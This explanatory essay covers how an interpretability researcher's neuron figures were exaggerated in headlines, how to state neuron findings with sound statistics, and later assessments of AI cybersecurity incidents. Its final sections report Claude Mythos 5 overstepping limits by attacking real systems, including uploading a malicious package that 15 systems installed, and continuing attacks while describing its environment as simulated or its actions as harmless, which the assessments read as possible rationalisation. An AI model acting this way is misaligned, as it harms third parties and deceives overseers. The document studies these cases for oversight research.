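Cammarata was also wary of putting a number on how clean networks are. In a footnote, he writes that he doesn't think a single score is very important, but that early reviewers of a draft without one felt "unanchored without even a rough number", so he restored his estimate that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. He adds that in the sets he had examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations, though he warns that these samples were relatively small.

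The reviewers' request was reasonable because "most neurons" could mean 55% or 95%, and the difference matters to someone deciding whether to study neurons directly. But a number is also the easiest part of an essay to repeat, and this essay takes 65 minutes to read.

### From the last layer to a headline

The next day, the Chinese news site Sina carried two articles about the essay. In the morning, it ran DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), whose headline said that 90% of neurons' functions could be explained. In the evening, it republished 高's article from the technology news site Leiphone. The article's headline began "Overturning everything!" and said that AI is not a black box and that 99% of neurons are clearly visible.

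| Where the figure appears | Share | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata, on an image model | 99% to 100% easily interpretable | Neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, retrained with a newer design |
| 高, in the body of the article | 99% to 100% fairly clear | Neurons in the last layer of the modern vision models tested |
| Leiphone's headline | 99% clearly visible | Neurons |
| Cammarata, on a language model | About 90% with one main job | Neuron poles in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B |
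| DeepTech深科技's headline | 90% explainable | Neurons' functions |

Leiphone's headline left out that the result came from the last layer of a retrained image model. The original network had been hardest to read in that layer, so the result is good evidence that a better design helps there, but it isn't an average over AI systems. Most people who read about AI in 2026 are also thinking of chatbots, and Cammarata's main estimate for language models was lower and more heavily qualified.

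The journalist 高 kept two of these limits in the text of the Chinese article, but not in its headline. 高 writes that the figure applies to the last layer of vision models, and explains that "clean", in Cammarata's sense, means that a network has a coherent organisation that people can read, not that each neuron has only one job.

Some of the praise extended the claim to AI alignment, the much larger task of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Cammarata had written that researchers could do "normal science" on a network's neurons and circuits. According to 高, an OpenAI researcher known as roon called the essay an important moment in the history of science and said that people could finally turn alignment into normal science. Researchers could understand every neuron in a model and still not know how to train one that behaves better.

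*Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026), an article for the technology site Futurism, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was among those who praised the essay. Landymore wrote that AI leaders saw in it a possible way of "solving" alignment, but that this depended on Cammarata being right.

### Critics and the author's reply

MIT Technology Review interviewed Cammarata the day after the essay drew wide attention. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of the magazine's article, another researcher had called the informal essay the most important AI paper of the year. The magazine also pointed to the timing. Over the summer, the public had learned that groups of AI agents built by leading companies had escaped their controls and disrupted parts of the internet, often without the companies noticing, and the industry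 was eager for better ways to oversee its systems.

Potts said the essay was little more than a hunch. This is closer than it sounds to Cammarata's own label, a working hypothesis, because the hypothesis rests partly on preliminary audits and so is partly a hunch. The essay's title doesn't indicate that its claims are tentative. Hilton, who thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

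Even these remarks lost some context as they spread. *Media Monitor* attributed them to MIT Technology Review. A day later, Newsroom America published *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, which lists the earlier summary as its only source. It quotes the critics without crediting MIT Technology Review.

Cammarata acknowledged that some people had taken his claims too far. He said the news was limited and not a full solution, and that he hoped to offer some optimism to an AI safety community that was short of it. Some of his informal answers were less cautious. According to 高, when someone on X asked whether his approach would work on future models that aren't transformers, he said yes and added that better-performing models are easier to interpret. That claim goes well beyond the models he had studied.

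The technical study he had promised came out on 10 November, nearly four weeks after the essay. By then the essay had been in the headlines for weeks. In the study, Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, write that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic" and that they are not claiming every neuron means one thing. They conclude that neurons are more interpretable than researchers had assumed, which is easier to defend than the claim that networks are already clean.

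### How 90% and 0.01% can both be right

Cammarata and Hilton can both offer their figures in good faith because they are counting different things. Suppose a network has two successive layers of 10,000 neurons each, and researchers can correctly describe 9,000 neurons in each layer, or 90% of them. Up to 100 million weights connect the two layers. If the same researchers can explain what 10,000 of those weights do, they understand 0.01% of the connections.

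Hilton's figure may come from applying ARC's standard rather than from counting weights. That standard requires an explanation to help estimate a model's performance from its weights, so someone who applies it will naturally put the share for the largest models close to zero, even if every neuron has a good label.

Both figures are better understood as judgements about how much work remains than as precise measurements. Cammarata's depends on what researchers choose to count. Calculating Hilton's would require dividing a model's workings into countable units, and researchers have not agreed on any. A reader who sees only one of the figures will think the job is either nearly finished (90%) or hardly begun (0.01%).

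Cammarata's figure is more useful to a researcher deciding whether to look at neurons directly or train a sparse autoencoder first. But it would badly mislead an official who wants to know whether auditors can predict how a model will behave, and Hilton's figure is closer to the truth about that.

### OpenAI's interest in Goodfire

While the argument went on, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, Cammarata's employer, for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The Information also reported, in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, that Altman took a particular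 interest in Cammarata's work during the talks about a possible acquisition or partnership.

The talks began before the essay came out, so its public reception can't have started them, and nothing in these reports suggests that the talks influenced what Cammarata wrote. But Goodfire sells interpretability research, and a claim that people can read most of a network affects what buyers think that research is worth. The difference between "most neurons" and "most of the model" could therefore matter a lot to a company deciding whether to spend billions of dollars.

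It also affects how much people trust safety checks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside groups that would independently evaluate the company's models for alignment, along with its safeguards and monitoring systems. If Goodfire reports that it found nothing alarming in a model, someone who remembers the 99% headline may assume that its researchers could see nearly everything inside. The programme's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are especially relevant to Goodfire because OpenAI had considered buying it.

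## How to state a finding no more strongly than the evidence allows

Researchers can write claims that stay accurate when someone copies them without the surrounding text. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) made an early case for stricter habits in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They thought the field relied too heavily on intuition and individual examples, which had sometimes produced only the illusion of progress. Their two case studies were saliency maps and research on single neurons. They also criticized the untested assumptions behind popular methods and the shortage of measurements. They wanted researchers to turn their intuitions into hypotheses that a test could prove wrong.

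Suppose a researcher notices that a neuron in a language model is very active on the word "Reykjavik" and seems to detect place names. The researcher defines a strong activation as one above half the neuron's maximum, then randomly samples 50 strong activations from a collection of news articles. In 47 of the 50 cases, the word is a place name.

### From one example to a prediction

The "Reykjavik" example shows only that the neuron can respond strongly to a place name. We would still learn little about the neuron's usual behaviour from a list of its ten strongest activations, though the list would look more impressive, because those ten are the most extreme cases.

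The random sample supports the claim that about 94% of the neuron's strong activations in these articles are on place names. It doesn't show what share of place names strongly activate the neuron. If the researcher drew 100 place names at random, only 15 might strongly activate it, perhaps because it responds only to capital cities. A reader told that the neuron "detects place names" would then be wrong about the other 85.

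The researcher has to intervene on the neuron to find out whether the model uses it. Suppose, in sentences where the next word is a place name, the model gives the right name an average probability of 30%. Switching off the neuron lowers this to 24%, whereas switching off other, equally active neurons leaves it at about 30%. The researcher can say that the neuron helps the model predict place names in those sentences, though the size of the effect depends on what replaces the neuron's activation. The neuron might help just as much with people's names, so the researcher should measure those too.

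Sometimes two explanations fit a sample equally well. Suppose all 47 place names were capitalised and came after a preposition such as "in" or "to", and the other three words did not. The neuron might then detect capitalised words after prepositions. The researcher can test this by writing down a prediction before the next experiment. If the neuron detects places, it should be active at the end of "a flight to Boston" but not at the end of "a letter to Margaret". If it detects capitalised words after prepositions, it should be active at the end of both. The researcher writes 50 such pairs and decides in advance to reject the place-name explanation unless the neuron is clearly more active on the place in at least 45. Success would be good evidence, because the explanation could have failed the test and the researcher could not adjust it afterwards.

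*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), which builds on Leavitt and Morcos, argues that a falsifiable claim about a fault in a model needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervention and clear criteria for success or failure. The 45-pair rule supplies a clear criterion. The ablation tests a predictable effect only if the researcher said beforehand roughly how far the probability should fall. The neuron would not be a stable unit if it did one job in news and another in fiction. According to the paper, causal methods come closer to this standard than other interpretability work, but their hypotheses are only weakly to moderately falsifiable.

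### What the interval covers

A sample of 50 gives an imprecise rate. The familiar formula for a 95% interval would put it between 87% and 101%, which is impossible, because that formula works badly for rates near 100%. The Wilson interval works better here. For an observed rate p in a sample of n, with z = 1.96, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.94 and n = 50, the 95% confidence interval is about 84% to 98%. If many researchers each drew a sample and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

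The calculation assumes that the 50 cases are independent. If 30 of them came from one travel article, the researcher would have much less information than 50 independent cases provide, and the real uncertainty would be wider. It also assumes that the researcher didn't choose the neuron because it did well on this sample. If someone tests 1,000 neurons that each have a true rate of 80%, about six will score 47 or more out of 50 by luck. A researcher who picks one of those six and reports 94% will probably get a lower rate from a new sample. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the neuron and writing its description with one set of examples, then testing the description on another.

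The interval also applies only to strong activations in news articles. If these make up 2% of the neuron's activations, nobody has examined the other 98%, which could be weak responses to places or to something unrelated. In poetry or computer code, the neuron might behave differently even when strongly active.

### Three ways to write the claim

The researcher would overstate the result by writing, "We found the neuron that the model uses to recognise places." The sample doesn't show that the model uses the neuron, that the neuron responds to most places, or that no other neuron does the same job.

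"This neuron may play a role in some aspects of geographical processing" is safe but nearly useless. It could be true of thousands of neurons, and readers can't tell from it whether 47 of the 50 activations fitted or only five. Adding "may" weakens a claim without telling readers what is uncertain.

This version matches the evidence: "In a random sample of 50 strong activations in news articles, 47 were on place names (94%, 95% interval 84% to 98%). We have not tested weaker activations or other kinds of text, and the neuron may instead respond to capitalised words after prepositions." If the test with Boston and Margaret succeeds, the researcher can delete the last clause. The title could be "A neuron whose strong activations in news text are mostly on place names", which is accurate on its own.

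### What to report about the test

Readers need to know how the researcher chose the examples, because ten passages support different conclusions depending on whether they are the strongest, a random sample or the ones that looked best. It helps to print a few random examples next to the striking ones.

Failures are often more informative than successes. Suppose a neuron seems to respond to place names, but three of the examples that activate it don't fit. If the three are people called Paris, Lincoln and Florence, the neuron might respond to certain words whatever they mean. If they are "embassy", "airport" and "border", it might respond to a broader idea of travel between places. The method's failure rate matters too, so someone who tried to describe 40 neurons and succeeded with six should report both numbers.

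A simple baseline shows how much the result adds. If place names make up 2% of the words in the articles, a random sample of 50 words would contain about one, so 47 is remarkable. In a gazetteer, where most words are place names, 47 might be ordinary. If the aim is to find place names in text, the researcher should also compare the neuron with a simple list of place names.

The researcher chose the cut-off for a strong activation, so the report should also give the rate at several other cut-offs. If the rate is 94% above half the maximum activation and 60% above a quarter of it, the description holds only near the top of the range. A claim about one neuron in one trained network doesn't require retraining, although the result should not change much when a different random set of examples is used. A claim that models of this kind develop a place-name neuron requires training the network again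 with different random seeds, because the neuron might appear in only one training run out of five.

The researcher should also run the whole procedure on a copy of the network with random weights, because automatically written explanations of sparse autoencoder latents scored about as well in random networks as in a trained one. If the procedure finds neurons in the random copy whose descriptions fit 90% of the time, a 94% fit in the trained network is weak evidence that training produced the response.

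A report should include negative results. If five teams look for a place-name neuron and only the one that finds it publishes, readers will overestimate how common such neurons are. A negative result is most useful when the researcher states how small an effect the test could have detected. If an ablation on ten sentences shows no change, ten sentences may have been too few to reveal one.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

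*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) places these habits in a general framework. It starts with a demonstration on the language model BERT with random weights. The researchers gave the network 300 sentences from film reviews and checked whether patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive. Several correlations passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment with some success, although the network had learned nothing. The researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, which would have removed the apparent finding. They are more worried about effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than those in a random network, because a standard correction would miss them.

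The paper treats an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about the network. Researchers choose which questions to ask, which explanations to consider and how to score mistakes. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = the average, over questions q, of D(true answer to q, answer that e gives),

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. In the place-name case, each question is whether a randomly drawn strong activation is on a place name. The explanation always answers yes, D is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and the estimated error is 3/50, or 6%. If the questions included weak activations, the same explanation might have a much larger error. So the figure is meaningful only if readers know which questions it covers.

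The paper separates four problems that researchers often lump together as fragility.

| Problem | In the place-name case | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Another 50 activations might include 44 place names, or 49 | A larger sample, an interval, and a correction if the researcher tested many neurons |
| Misspecification | No short label fits the neuron well | Reporting how much error the best label leaves |
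| Non-identifiability | "Place name" and "capitalised word after a preposition" fit equally well | A test on which the two explanations disagree |
| A claim about something nobody measured | The researcher measures what activates the neuron but claims that the model uses it | An intervention, or a narrower claim |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers non-identifiability the deepest of these, because more data of the same kind can't fix it. With 5,000 strong activations instead of 50, the interval would narrow to about 93% to 95%, but both explanations would still fit. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits, rather than choosing one arbitrarily, until someone finds evidence that distinguishes between them.

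These checks can take little compute, because researchers can reuse stored activations to see how much an estimate varies, and can randomise one part of a trained model without retraining it. Suppose a finding is stronger in the real network than in each of 20 randomised versions. If the real network were no different from the others in the relevant way, the chance of this result would be at most 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. But the paper calls beating a random network a low bar. A neuron thought to detect places could pass that test easily and still be detecting capital letters. The framework also makes researchers' choice of questions visible, but it can't stop them from choosing questions that favour the answer they want.

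### How far exploratory work should follow the rules

The paper's rules on controls, uncertainty and scope are meant "to be taken literally", but its framework isn't meant for exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses. Leavitt and Morcos also accept intuition as a starting point, but more warily, because they think the field has too often stopped there. Someone who has just noticed a neuron responding to "Reykjavik" should not have to build 20 randomised networks before looking at a second example. But once the researcher tells other people that the neuron detects place names, they will treat the claim as a finding, even if it came from exploration. An exploratory post can skip most of the tests, but explaining how the author picked the examples takes only one sentence.

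Nanda's *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025) is mainly about finished work. He recommends one to three specific claims, rigorous evidence for each, and a short narrative that readers will understand and remember. This partly agrees with Leavitt and Morcos, since specific claims are easier to refute. The call for a memorable narrative is harder to reconcile with the advice to report every explanation that the evidence hasn't ruled out. "This neuron detects places" is a better story than "this neuron detects places, or else capitalised words after prepositions", so an author will be tempted to leave out the second possibility. The best way to resist is to run an experiment that distinguishes between the two.

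*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a position close to the pragmatic one that Nanda's team adopted, but adds that a test of usefulness with no control and no estimate of uncertainty can also produce a false success.

The December 2025 post *high level approaches to rigor in interpretability* treats rigour as a matter of degree. Its author, known as a sceptic of mechanistic interpretability, thought much of the early work amounted to "just-so stories" but has noticed an improvement. He or she ranks three broad approaches by how much assurance they can provide and sees advantages and drawbacks in each. Thinking in degrees also makes sense for the place-name neuron. A random sample may be enough for deciding what to study next, but building a safety monitor on the neuron also requires the interventions and the tests on new text.

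### Reports on which others act

Regulators and the victims of a security breach often have to act before the research is complete. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. The models were meant to retrieve secret data from fictional targets without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it.

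The July report stated as fact that Claude "believed" the registry was part of the simulation. Its evidence was what Claude had written in its reasoning. The report also judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew the claim about Claude's belief. The company wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when it had only Claude's own statements to go on.

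The new assessment concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions.

The July report also described a single run as somewhat encouraging, because an internal research model stopped its attack after recognising a real company. Anthropic later reran that model many times from the same point, and it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns. The report had described the original run accurately and had warned against drawing conclusions from three incidents, but the run turned out not to be typical of the model's behaviour.

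The September assessment also used interpretability to check whether what the models said matched their internal state. Researchers used natural language autoencoders, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method, to describe activations in words. They also used a template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. They counted an answer as showing rationalisation only if at least three of five sets of descriptions each contained ten or more tokens with signs of it.

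| What the researchers looked for | How often they found it | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of words such as "probably" where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated | 11.6% of token positions | 8.2% in matched text |
| Descriptions indicating that the environment was real where Mythos 5 called it simulated | 44 of 234 actions (19%) | None given |
| Signs of rationalisation where Mythos 5 said its actions were harmless | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) | None given |
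| Signs of rationalisation where the research model said it would not attack a real target, then carried on | 10 of 210 answers (5%) | No reliable signs where it accepted that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic wrote that the results for Mythos 5 were inconclusive on their own but "weakly suggestive" that its statements didn't fully reflect what it represented internally. That wording is about right, because the descriptions are sometimes invented, which makes the 19% figure hard to interpret. It would help to run the same test on an exercise that really was simulated. If that environment was described as real just as often, the 44 cases would be no evidence of hidden doubt.

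The comparison for the research model's answers may be weak. The model said it would not attack a real target in 225 answers, but went on with the task in all but 15 of them. If the comparison used only those 15, there would be a nearly even chance of finding no rationalisation among them even if the true rate were the same 5%.

Anthropic also gave an innocent explanation for some of its own evidence. A description such as "building a justification for continuing" might only summarise the text, because the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated. In the assessment, Anthropic lists each method's limitations and says it trusts the models' written reasoning and answers more than the interpretability results. The conclusion about biased reasoning would therefore still hold if all four rows of the table were wrong.

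The words "weakly suggest" appear in the section's heading and in the summary, so readers see the doubt along with the claim, unlike in the title of Cammarata's essay. The figures are worded less carefully. One, which shows two selected examples, is titled "NLAs imply rationalization in Mythos 5 follow-up answers". Someone who saw only that image would not learn that the signal appeared in 4% of the answers or that it had an innocent explanation.

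In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined a separate case, in which Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of a UK AI Security Institute test in nine of 43 runs. These actions affected real people and organisations. The rate is 21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent.

The institute published its own investigation the same day, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers reran the test in simulation and found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Evaluators can do this without first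 determining what the model believed.
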